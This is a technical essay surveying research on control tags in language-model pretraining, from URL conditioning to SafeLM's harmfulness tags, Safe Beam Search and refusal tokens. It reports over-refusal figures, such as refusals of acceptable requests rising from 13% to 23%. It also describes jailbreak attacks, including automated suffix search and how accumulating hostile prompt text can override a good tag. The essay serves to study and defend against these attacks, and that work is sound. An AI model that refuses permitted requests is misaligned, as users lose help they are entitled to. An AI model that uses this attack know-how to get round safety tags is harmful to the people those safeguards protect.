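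Naming a source in the prompt can change a model's accuracy as well as its style. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model scored 54.7% with no web address and no worked examples. It scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with 4chan's. The gain from Fact Monster's address accounts for 6.2 points of the 7.3-point gap between the two sites. Some of that gain may come from format, since trivia pages are full of questions followed by answers.

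### Groups and meanings

Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string to find out why the addresses speed up learning. The average score stayed at 56.7%. The model can use a random string to group pages, but the string contains no information about what those pages have in common, so grouping alone can produce the gain. Short topic descriptions written by another language model worked almost as well (56.6%), while keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%.

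Steering with a new address takes more than grouping documents, because an invented name can help only if the model has learned what the words in it mean. The researchers also made up a suitable address for each test, such as a fictional quiz site, which raised the MeCo model's average score by half a point. They tested the scrambled-address model without tags, so that test explains the faster learning but doesn't show whether scrambled addresses can steer a model. A "good" token in conditional training starts out like a scrambled address, with no meaning until the model has trained on enough of the text that follows it.

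The training objective gives the model surprisingly little reason to learn what a tag means. Over a whole document $x$, the tag can save the model at most as much information as the tag itself contains:

$$\sum_t I(x_t; f \mid x_{<t}) = I(x; f) \le H(f).$$

Here $I(x_t; f \mid x_{<t})$ is the information the tag provides about token $t$ beyond what the earlier text provides, and $H(f)$ is the entropy of the tag, a measure of how hard it is to guess. A tag with two values provides at most one bit per document. The MeCo model's prediction error corresponds to about 3.7 bits per token, so a document of 1,000 tokens takes about 3,700 bits to encode, and a two-way tag can save at most one of them. Most of the saving comes near the beginning, before the source is clear from the text itself. Tagging every sentence gives the model this signal many times per document, but when only 5% of sentences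 are "good", each tag still provides less than a third of a bit on average.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared different kinds of tags in 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They tagged 90% of the text throughout training. The model tagged with full web addresses matched the ordinary one after only 60 billion tokens. Neither a quality score nor a label for topic and format sped up training. The quality score, which rates how educational a page is, is the closest of these tags to a preference signal. However, it had only three values in this corpus because the dataset's makers had already discarded low-scoring pages.

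A follow-up suggests that the problem was coarse tags. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same model size and corpus but gave the quality score to one decimal place and let a language model write free-form topic labels. The table shows average scores on nine standard tests, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Tag before the document | Coarse version | Fine version |
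|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Web address (site name only, or in full) | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| No tag | 46.7 | 46.7 |

The pattern is consistent, and the scores above the baseline are averages of three runs, but no difference exceeds one point. The amount of information in a tag can't fully explain whether it helps. The coarse topic label has 576 values and the finer quality score about 26, yet only the quality score helped. The benefits of different tags also didn't add together. A model with both the full address and the fine quality score learned faster at first but ended up about level with the ordinary one.

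The first of these two studies also tried Gao and colleagues' MeCo recipe, which uses plain text only at the end of training, and found no gain over ordinary training. Its researchers cite differences in data, models and tests as possible reasons. So a second team has confirmed that addresses can speed up learning, but not that MeCo's schedule does.

A tag that doesn't speed up training can still steer. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* tested this with a technique called guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a tag. It computes the logits twice, with the tag ($\ell_f$) and with an empty one ($\ell_\varnothing$), and samples from

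$$\ell_\varnothing + \gamma\,(\ell_f - \ell_\varnothing).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary effect of the tag, and a higher value strengthens it. Topic tags with $\gamma = 1.5$ raised GPT-4o's score for continuations of 50 health prompts from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10. The same tag had no effect on a model trained without tags. Steering with quality scores was less reliable, and on history prompts the model trained without tags did better with the quality tag than the model trained with it.

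Under a tag for personal blogs about fashion, with guidance at $\gamma = 2$, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". The tag selects a subject as well as a style, and strong enough guidance towards the subject overrides the facts.

### Guessing badly without a tag

When Gao and colleagues tagged every training document with its web address and skipped the final stage of training on plain text, the model's average score without tags fell to 50.3%, more than five points below ordinary training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, its score fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since the model had never been trained on a document without an address in front.

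The mixture formula suggests a second cause. A tagged document trains the first factor, the prediction given the source, but does little to train the second, the guess about the source, because the tag already identifies it. Only untagged text trains the guess. In the earlier example, a model that never learned to guess might stay at even odds after the formal, encyclopedia-like opening sentence. It would then give an insult a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.011.

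In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in an artificial language whose hidden properties they knew. A grammar builds each string in five steps, and each step replaces every symbol with two or three new ones. Each step has two possible sets of rules, so five binary choices define 32 grammars. The tags reveal none, one, three or all five of these choices. Half of the training strings carry tags, and the rest have blanks in their place. The models were small, with 12 layers and roughly 85 million parameters.

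The researchers then removed the tags, gave each model the beginning of a string and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically. The table shows the percentage of correct strings.

| Choices revealed by tags in training | Prompt of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
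| All five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

With short prompts, the models that relied on detailed tags failed. With longer prompts they recovered, and the models trained with partial tags did slightly better than the untagged model. The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the hidden choices from the models' activations. After five symbols, the probes did no better than chance on models trained with three or five choices revealed, but they did much better on the untagged model. By 50 or 100 symbols, the difference had mostly disappeared. So the heavily tagged models seem to have failed because they couldn't identify which grammar was in use.

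The tagged models' collapse to zero on the grammar test is hard to reconcile with how well they predicted single symbols. Without tags, all the models predicted the next symbol about equally well at every position the researchers checked. If the tagged models really could not tell how to continue after five symbols, their predictions should have been worse there. One possible reason is that the loss measures one symbol at a time after correct text, while the grammar test has the model write the rest of the string itself. The finished strings are between 32 and 243 symbols long, and a single mistake fails the whole string. The untagged model also scored zero when its prompt was only one symbol long, so a short enough prompt can bring the score to zero with or without tags. The direction of the effect seems believable, but the numbers probably exaggerate its size.

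The effect is much milder with real text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with URLs beat the ordinary one by 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points with none. Higuchi and colleagues' account would predict this, since five examples give the model more text from which to guess its mode.

*Beyond URLs* found no lasting damage to a model's ability to infer what kind of document it is reading. The study put an empty tag in front of each document and trained probes on each model's activations at the 100th token to identify the document's topic, quality and author. The model trained without tags did worst on all three. This is compatible with the grammar study, because Higuchi and colleagues' models had caught up by about 100 tokens. Tags may help a model organise what it knows about sources while making it slower to recognise a source from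 the first few words. User prompts are often short, so a developer who trains on tags should either supply one at inference or include enough untagged text in training.

Another remedy is to put the tag after the document, so that the model learns to predict it from the text, which it doesn't need to do when the tag comes first. In *Beyond URLs*, fine-grained topic labels and coarse quality scores both helped in this position, and the model matched ordinary training with 20% fewer tokens. Fine-grained quality scores didn't help. The model predicted them very accurately, but its activations carried less information about topic, so training may have focused too much on the extra task. Korbak and colleagues' conditional training already provides some of this practice, because the model learns to predict each sentence's tag from the preceding text.

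Large developers have begun to use such tags. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model that uses 11 billion parameters per token. Its developers began each training example with a line giving its content type, language, domain and source. They first trained the model to predict this line along with the text. Later, they excluded the line from the loss because they hypothesized that the model had already learned to use it.

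### How separate the modes are inside the model

A model has representational separation between two kinds of text if its activations for them differ in a consistent way that a simple classifier can detect. This separation doesn't guarantee that the model writes differently on request, because a classifier can detect information that the model never uses when it writes. A model that writes differently on request may also lack this separation.

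Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, is just as easy to misread. In *Beyond URLs*, the model trained with the full URL in front of each document directed much of its attention to the opening "https://", which is the same on almost every page. Yet a model trained with only "https://" in front of each document did no better than one trained the ordinary way.

Li and colleagues' study of 4chan data connects the two kinds of evidence. Its internal measure is entanglement. If each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length one in the model's activations, its entanglement is

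$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

the overlap with its closest neighbour. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, so one could change it without disturbing them. An entanglement of 1 means that some other feature lies along the same line. With three features in a plane, some overlap is unavoidable. The best arrangement puts their lines 60 degrees apart, and each has an entanglement of 0.5.

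A toy transformer had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. The lowest possible average entanglement was 0.43, but the well-represented features settled at about 0.8. Rare features started higher and fell towards that level with more examples.

Li and colleagues couldn't list every feature in the models of about 1 billion parameters, so they used probes instead of measuring entanglement directly. Each probe classified text as toxic or not from the output of one attention head, a small unit that gathers information from earlier tokens. Adding 4chan text, up to a quarter of the corpus, raised the probes' average accuracy across the 384 heads by only about one percentage point. But it also increased the number of heads with very accurate probes, which matters more because the steering method uses only the best heads. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction, about 6 were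 toxic words in the model trained on clean text and about 11 in the model trained with 4chan data.

### What the separation is good for

Adding 4chan text to the pretraining data gave the base model a clearer internal representation of toxicity but also made its output more toxic. When 4chan text made up 10% of the corpus, toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 100, rose from 41 to 50 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, and from 31 to 46 on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings chosen to provoke toxic endings.

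It does make the toxicity easier to remove. Li and colleagues steered the models during generation by shifting the output of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction. The last column is the prediction loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much the steering damages the model's general ability.

| Corpus | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
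| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, the 4chan model with weak steering is less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and the steering does far less damage. But on RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have nearly the same toxicity and loss. The 4chan model was also trained on more text overall, so a little of the improvement may come from the extra training.

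The benefit extends beyond editing activations. Asking for respectful text in the prompt lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score from 50 to 29, and the clean model's from 41 to 32. This kind of prompt is the closest thing in the study to a control token, and the model trained on more abusive text responded to it better. Direct preference optimization lowered the 4chan model's score to 27 and the clean model's to 39. Supervised finetuning made little difference to either.

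Adding toxic data stops helping once it makes up somewhere between 10% and 15% of the corpus. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and then rose, but stayed below the clean model's level. After preference optimization, the best ToxiGen score came at 15% and the best RealToxicityPrompts score at 10%. The researchers don't explain the turning point. In the toy model, entanglement fell towards the level of the other features, so extra examples eventually add less separation. Meanwhile, the base model kept getting more toxic up to a share of 20%, so steering had more toxicity to remove. Li and colleagues warn that the best share for other models has to be found by experiment.

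The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. An automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests succeeded about 80% of the time against both models without steering. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. That is a difference of 15 prompts out of 200, which could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two earlier methods that add a toxicity label to the pretraining text, as a number or a sentence, and prompt the model for non-toxic text at inference. These scored 22 and 19 on ToxiGen but 28 and 30 on RealToxicityPrompts, hardly better than the clean model with no intervention. The 4chan model with weak steering did better on both benchmarks. However, the comparison did not include a model trained on labeled 4chan text. A clean corpus contains very little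 toxic text to label, so the model gets few chances to learn a separate toxic mode that it could then avoid.

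## Harmfulness tags in larger models and decoding that avoids them

A team at NVIDIA devised the two labelling methods that Li and colleagues used for comparison. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored 2,000-token samples with the Perspective API, then trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on them. One method put a number before the sample, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and the other put a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The researchers labelled only some of the clear cases. With the sentence method, 3.7% of samples had a toxic label, 31% had a non-toxic one, and the remaining 65% had no label.

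The researchers had the models continue each prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. Putting the non-toxic sentence in front of the prompt cut that rate by 61% for the labelled models, compared with ordinary training. Replacing the toxic samples in the corpus with non-toxic ones cut it by only 17%. But without the sentence, the labelled models lost nearly all of their advantage, because the labels had given them a non-toxic mode but had not much changed how they wrote by default.

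*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the test prompts, had already described training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further on documents that began with a token marking them as toxic or non-toxic. Further training on non-toxic text alone worked better. Google later used toxicity tokens in PaLM 2, a much larger model.

In all these methods, the developer requests a kind of text by supplying its label. SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model by Maini and colleagues, has only one tag, which marks unsafe text, and the developer never supplies it. Instead, the model estimates how likely the tag is to come next, and a decoding program treats that probability as a warning.

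### What SafeLM reads

SafeLM's corpus starts from the educational web pages, code and mathematics used to train SmolLM2, a family of small open models. Maini and colleagues wrote a rubric for scoring the web pages from 0 to 5. Mild swearing scores 1, a minor personal insult 2, a stereotype or moderate violence 3, a slur or encouragement of self-harm 4, and a violent threat or instructions for a crime 5. A page gets the highest score that applies. The forum page from the earlier sections would get a 2 for its insult, or a 5 if the phone number was published without its owner's consent.

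The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score a sample of pages for harmfulness, then trained a lightweight classifier on those scores. They ran this classifier and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, on the full corpus and took the higher of the two scores, which catches more unsafe text but also produces more false alarms. Some of the models they tried as scorers scored harmless pages far too high. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, because it opened with a joke about the Sun. A smaller Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity".

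For pages that scored 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions as podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations, all for schoolchildren. Its instructions were to make every sentence safe even out of context. This produced over 100 billion tokens. One source page was the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that it comes from a painful time and that racism was often behind such killings. The rewriting was meant to keep the facts and remove the harm, but the printed opening of the conversation mentions neither Duluth nor 1920.

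Pages that scored 4 or 5 were the basis for dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which Maini and colleagues call moral education. In the full recipe, the model also trains on the original unsafe text, with warning tags inserted.

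### A tag that works as a warning

Within an unsafe segment, Maini and colleagues insert the tag at random positions amounting to 5% of the segment's length. They also tried 3% and 10%, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. Safe text never contains the tag. If $\tau$ is the tag and $h$ is the text so far, a perfectly trained model would therefore give it a probability of about

$$p(\tau \mid h) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{unsafe} \mid h).$$

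A model that considers the text equally likely to be safe or unsafe should give the tag a probability of 0.025, and one that is certain the text is unsafe should give it only 0.05. Even in the middle of a bomb recipe, the model would write the tag at only one position in twenty. But a program can read the tag's probability at every position, so it can act long before the tag appears.

*How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post from December 2023 or earlier, proposes the same use for Korbak and colleagues' sentence tags. It suggests reading a bad tag's probability before the program blocks the tag, as a "warning light" that shows when a prompt is making bad behaviour more likely. It also proposes separate tags for deceit, anger, crime and so on, which a developer could allow in fiction and block in customer service. Its author concedes that such tags cover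 only the kinds of bad behaviour that someone has thought to label, and that a model trained to imitate a classifier is probably as hard to protect against deliberately misleading text as the classifier itself.

SafeLM inserts its harmfulness tags at random positions, which *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) criticises because a tag may come before the unsafe content it is meant to mark. That paper's method places tags and written reflections between segments, so that each one applies to the text before it. This is clearly better for judging text already written, but an early tag is partly an advantage as a warning, since it teaches the model to expect harm from the lead-up. The drawback is that the harmless openings of unsafe pages also contain tags, so harmless text that resembles them will also trigger a warning.

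There is a less obvious problem with scattering tags through all unsafe text. In training, a long unsafe passage almost always contains a tag. The chance that 100 tokens contain none is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. But a user's harmful request contains no tags, however long it is, and an ideal model would take their absence as evidence that the text is safe:

$$\frac{p(\text{unsafe} \mid h)}{p(\text{safe} \mid h)} = 0.95^{\,n} \times \text{(odds from the words alone)},$$

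where $n$ is the number of tokens without a tag. Suppose the words alone make it 1,000 to 1 that a request is unsafe. After 100 tokens without a tag, the odds fall to about 6 to 1. After 200, they are nearly 30 to 1 in favour of safety, and the tag's probability has dropped from almost 0.05 to below 0.002.

It is unclear how much of this a real model learns. SafeLM's instruction tuning included a small share of completions with tags, which may counteract it. A more direct remedy would be to leave some unsafe text untagged in pretraining, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did with a tenth of their toxic samples. If a tenth of unsafe segments had no tags, the absence of tags could reduce the odds that a segment is unsafe by at most a factor of about ten.

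### Safe Beam Search

Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, called beams, and extends them in parallel, so that the program isn't committed to the most probable word at each point. Maini and colleagues add a check on the tag. With $k$ beams, each step of Safe Beam Search works like this:

1. Extend every beam with each of its $N$ most probable next tokens, which gives $kN$ candidates.
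2. For each candidate, compute the log-probability of the whole text, and run the model once more to get the probability that the warning tag comes next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the $k$ candidates with the highest log-probabilities as the new beams.

When generation ends, the program returns the most probable beam.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, and the answer so far is "You". With one beam and four candidates (the numbers are invented), a step might look like this:

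| Next word | Probability | Probability of the tag after it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| can | 0.50 | 0.031 | discarded |
| could | 0.20 | 0.026 | discarded |
| should | 0.12 | 0.009 | becomes the new beam |
| may | 0.08 | 0.014 | passes the check but is less probable than "should" |

Ordinary beam search would continue with "can", which probably leads to instructions. An answer that begins "You should" might still turn harmful, but it could also become "You should talk to your partner". The program repeats the check at every token. Each check covers only one token ahead, but the tag's probability reflects the whole passage likely to follow, because the tags in training fell anywhere in an unsafe segment.

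The weakness of step 3 is that it always discards half the candidates, even when none is harmful. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the candidates' tag probabilities might be 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004. These differences are meaningless, but if the probability for "Canberra" is 0.0003, the program discards it and writes something else. This matters little where a synonym will do, and a search with more beams can sometimes still reach the right word through a different sequence. Factual answers are probably affected most, because names and numbers have no synonyms.

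The opposite case, in which all four continuations lead to harm, is worse. If their tag probabilities are between 0.046 and 0.049, the program keeps the two lowest and continues, because the rule has no condition for stopping. It can stop by accident when the tag itself is among the candidates and ends up in the answer. Sam and colleagues count such answers separately as short circuits and point out that a developer can replace them with a standard refusal.

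An absolute limit on the tag probability could fix this if a given probability meant the same thing in every context. With a limit of 0.01, all four candidates for the capital of Australia would pass and all four harmful ones would fail, which would trigger a refusal. But the condition may not hold, because the absence of tags lowers the probability further as the text gets longer. At 200 tokens, the request in the earlier calculation would fall below the limit. Ranking avoids this problem because the candidates at any one step are equally long, so the absence of tags lowers their odds by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

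The extra check requires running the model on every candidate instead of only on the survivors, though Maini and colleagues call it lightweight. With 10 beams and 4 continuations for each, it takes 40 runs per token, compared with 10 for ordinary beam search. Using only 2 continuations would take fewer runs, but exactly $k$ candidates would then survive the tag check, so the likelihood the model assigns to each candidate would not affect which ones are kept.

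### Tokens added during finetuning

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) controlled refusals with a threshold and needed no special pretraining. They finetuned Llama-3 8B on conversations in which every refusal began with a refusal token and every other answer began with a response token. At inference, the program computes the probability of the refusal token before the answer starts and inserts the token if that probability exceeds a threshold $T$. The developer can change $T$ to adjust how often the model refuses without retraining it.

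Their refusals cover more than safety. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model corrects the premise and names H. G. Wells as the author, but with a high threshold it makes up a date.

The evaluation had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that only resembled them. Training with the two tokens raised the F1 score, which combines missed refusals and mistaken ones, from 0.918 to 0.940 even with ordinary sampling. Lowering the threshold to $T = 0.1$ made the model refuse more of what it should, but it also raised refusals of acceptable requests from 13% to 23%, and F1 ended slightly lower. Jain and colleagues had more success with a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal. Lowering the threshold for only the two kinds that the model missed most often raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946, with almost no increase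 in mistaken refusals.

The tokens did not fully bind the model to what followed. A judge model compared each token with the answer after it:

| Token at the start | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1,019 | 29 |
| Response | 46 | 277 |

After a refusal token, 3% of the outputs were answers, many of which began with a disclaimer about having no opinions and then gave opinions. After a response token, 14% of the outputs were refusals. These 46 errors were on the cautious side, but they show that the wording of a request can override the token.

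With a refusal token, the model commits to refusing or answering before the answer begins. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) instead finetunes a model to produce a special token at any point where harmful content appears or is about to appear. This is closer to SafeLM's tag, since the model can produce the token partway through an answer that started harmlessly. It also leaves the rest of the model's output nearly unchanged, whereas ordinary safety training has to replace a harmful answer with a refusal.

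Tagging a pretraining corpus is worthwhile mainly if finetuning isn't enough to teach the model such a token. Maini and colleagues argue that it isn't, because the next round of finetuning erases what the model learned about the token.

### What the safety figures include

The table shows how Maini and colleagues' models did on the mathematics test from the opening section as the researchers added each kind of data.

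| Training | Attack success rate after the mathematics (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| The same, with rewritten pages added | 33.6 |
| Also with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| Also with moral education | 20.0 |
| Also with warning tags | about 8 |
| Ordinary pretraining, tags only in instruction tuning | about 30 |

Moral education brought the smallest of the three data gains in Maini and colleagues' figures, though they credit it with the largest. It added 5 points, compared with 10 for the rewritten pages and 8.5 for the refusals. They added the data in a fixed order, so each gain also depends on what was already there. Moral education might have helped more if it had come first, because Llama wrote it from the refusal dialogues and it covers much the same lessons.

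None of the figures down to 20.0% can involve Safe Beam Search, because those models had no tag to avoid. Maini and colleagues never state outright which decoding method they used for the 8%, but *Beyond Safe Data* describes SafeLM's tags as substantially less effective without the search, which suggests that they used it. If so, the final drop of 12 points could come from training on tagged text, the decoding, or both. Separating these effects would require comparing the 8% with the tagged model's figure under ordinary sampling. The same doubt applies to the base models, for which Maini and colleagues report attack success rates of 44% with ordinary pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining.

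The comparison of 8% with 30% doesn't isolate the effect of adding the tags during pretraining. The 30% model had ordinary pretraining, presumably on raw web data, so it lacked the rewritten pages, the refusals and the moral education as well as early tags. It is fairer to compare each model with one trained on the same data without tags. Tags in pretraining lowered the rate from 20.0% to about 8%, and tags in instruction tuning lowered it from 38.8% to about 30%. These gains, about 12 and 9 points, are much closer than the 8% and 30% rates. In relative terms the early tags still look better, since they removed more than half of the remaining successes and the late ones removed less than a quarter. Testing timing alone would require a model with all of SafeLM's data and tags only in instruction tuning.

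Developers who already have a finished model may want the benefit without pretraining a new one. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026) tests whether distillation can transfer SafeLM's safety to models that had ordinary pretraining, including Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and whether the transferred safety withstands further finetuning.

Measured general ability changed little. Training on SafeLM's data without tags gave an average of 42.9% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for raw web data and 42.7% for only the safest text. These results don't support Maini and colleagues' warning that training only on the safest text risks a significant loss of knowledge. If anything, factual recall fell slightly when the rewritten pages were added. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were 35.2% for raw data, 34.6% for the safest text and 33.0% with the rewritten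 pages added. That fits the missing facts in the Duluth example, though a gap of two points is weak evidence.

Maini and colleagues contradict themselves on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In their introduction they concede "modest impacts on helpfulness", but in their results section they report no apparent loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and in a caption there they claim an improvement. They may have had different decoding methods in mind in the two places. In their study of start times, Sam and colleagues found that models given safety data earlier in training refused slightly fewer harmless requests under ordinary sampling but slightly more under Safe Beam Search.

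Safe Beam Search can also lower the attack success rate without improving the model's judgment. The judge doesn't count vague or very short answers as successful attacks, so an answer that breaks off at a warning tag counts as safe, as does one that rambles because the program kept discarding the best words. Sam and colleagues checked the quality of answers to harmless requests, with reassuring results. With early safety data, a larger share of the answers that weren't refusals were helpful.

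### When to introduce the safety data

Sam and colleagues studied start times using SafeLM's data and architecture, and found that the best start depended on the decoding method. Starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best for Safe Beam Search, while starting 20% or 60% of the way through often worked best for ordinary sampling. After further training on mathematics, the 20% start did best with ordinary sampling.

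The split may arise because the two decoding methods rely on different things. Safe Beam Search uses only the tag's probability, and that estimate should improve with more training on tagged text. A model whose tagged training starts 60% of the way through pretraining has 240 billion tokens in which to learn what the tag means, while one that starts at the beginning has 600 billion. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag, so the model has to write safely by default. The early-start model may be worse at this because it has also spent longer learning to predict unsafe text. Sam and colleagues also suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge before it is trained on safety data, and otherwise learns shallow rules. They present both explanations as hypotheses.

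A later start also means less safety data in total, so the study does not isolate timing. Sam and colleagues reply that the amount can't be the full explanation, because the safest model was often not the one with the most safety data. That is right, but a later start also means less unsafe text and more ordinary safe text, and a balance between these could make an intermediate start best even if the order of the data made no difference. Minder and colleagues' comparison on identical tokens is the better design. A pretraining run at this scale took 32 high-end GPUs about a week, which helps explain why nobody has yet tried every combination.

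Safe Beam Search did not always work best with the earliest start. When Sam and colleagues used an automated search to find text that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted the attack much better under Safe Beam Search than the one that started at the beginning. Under ordinary sampling, start time did not noticeably affect resistance to this attack. The model that started at the beginning had the most practice with the tag, so something besides practice seems to matter.

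Introducing safety data earlier in pretraining did not reduce general ability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2% with safety data from the start, 36.7% with it from 20% of the way through, 35.6% with it from 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only. Most of the difference between using safety data from the start and using only safe text comes from TriviaQA, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. By contrast, Maini and colleagues found that adding rewritten pages to safe text slightly lowered the score on the same test. Probably neither study has found a reliable effect on knowledge.

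Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell safe web text from unsafe text, using each model's activations at the last token of each of 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples. The probes separated the two kinds of text better when the safety data started earlier. This effect was slight without tags and clearer with them. The separation was greater in the last layer than in the first or the thirteenth.

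Part of that result follows from how a language model produces its output. The logit of any token is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. If the last layer's activations are $a$ and the tag's output weights are $w_\tau$, then

$$\ell_\tau = w_\tau \cdot a,$$

which has the same form as a linear probe. A model that has learned to give the tag a higher probability in unsafe text must therefore carry information about harmfulness in its last layer, in a form that a linear probe can read. The probes confirm that SafeLM's tag has become a working detector of unsafe text. Whether the model then writes differently depends on a decoding program that uses the detector, and this may be why the clearest separation went with the safest answers under Safe Beam Search but not under ordinary sampling.

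## Whether a control token can prevent a switch of mode

Suppose again that a user pastes in two hundred lines of careless code after a good tag. What the model writes next depends on whether the tags in training marked whole documents or single lines. A tag that marked a whole document is evidence about where the document came from, but the careless lines are evidence too, and enough of them outweigh the tag. If every line had its own tag, the program can put a fresh good tag before each line the model writes. That tag describes only the coming line, and in training the scorer had passed every line that followed a good tag, however bad the lines above it were. A perfectly trained model would therefore keep writing acceptable lines after any amount of careless code.

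### When the text outweighs the tag

In the earlier example of an encyclopedia and a forum, the tag named the source and was never wrong. A preference tag comes from a fallible scorer, so some documents with a good tag come from sources the developer would not want the model to imitate. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 100 documents tagged good comes from a hostile source, and that each hostile sentence in the prompt is four times as likely there as elsewhere. After $n$ hostile sentences, the odds are

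$$\frac{p(\text{hostile source} \mid \text{good}, n)}{p(\text{other source} \mid \text{good}, n)} = \frac{1}{99} \times 4^{n}.$$

| Hostile sentences in the prompt | Chance of hostile source, starting at 1 in 100 | Chance of hostile source, starting at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 72% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 29% |
| 7 | 99% | 62% |

With tags a hundred times cleaner, a user needs only about three more sentences to switch the model's mode ($\log 100 / \log 4 \approx 3.3$), which a determined user can easily write.

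The example treats the tag only as a clue to the source. If the tag instead records the document's average score, three insults in a document with a good average imply that the rest is long and very clean, so an ideal model would continue politely. But few documents open with abuse and still have a good average, so a real model has few examples to learn this from. It probably follows the more common pattern, in which abuse is followed by more abuse.

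### What a fresh tag guarantees

If 95 of every 100 replies after a string of insults are abusive, an ideal model given a new "good" tag chooses among the other five. But a tag at the start of an answer covers only the first segment, and even a tag on every segment guarantees only what the scorer measures. If the scorer checks spacing but not bugs, an ideal model continuing careless code would space it perfectly and quite possibly repeat the same bugs.

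Scorer errors do more damage in a hostile context. If the scorer's error rates don't depend on the preceding text $h$, then

$$\frac{p(\text{harmful} \mid \text{good}, h)}{p(\text{harmless} \mid \text{good}, h)} = \frac{p(\text{harmful} \mid h)}{p(\text{harmless} \mid h)} \times \frac{p(\text{good} \mid \text{harmful})}{p(\text{good} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

Suppose the scorer tags 2% of abusive sentences and all harmless ones as good. On a page where 1% of sentences are abusive, about 1 in 5,000 of the sentences tagged good is abusive. After a string of insults, where 95% of sentences are abusive, 28% of those tagged good are abusive. A stricter threshold that tagged only 5% of harmless sentences and 0.01% of abusive ones as good would reduce the 28% to about 4%. This may be the best argument for the very cautious toxicity threshold that Korbak and colleagues chose.

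A model that has learned the tag imperfectly behaves as if it had a worse scorer, because the last factor in the formula is larger than it should be. Even then, a fresh tag works better than a document tag. As hostile text accumulates, a document tag loses all its influence, and the rate of abuse approaches 95%, the hostile source's rate. A fresh tag applies the same reduction at every sentence, so with the 2% scorer the rate stays at 28%.

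The effect of unfamiliar input is harder to estimate. The model learned what a good tag means from pages in the corpus, and an attacker can search for prompts that resemble none of them. A good tag in front of a user's vile sentence is also unfamiliar. A consistent scorer would never have given such a sentence a good tag, so the training data has no examples of what should follow.

### A theorem about prompts

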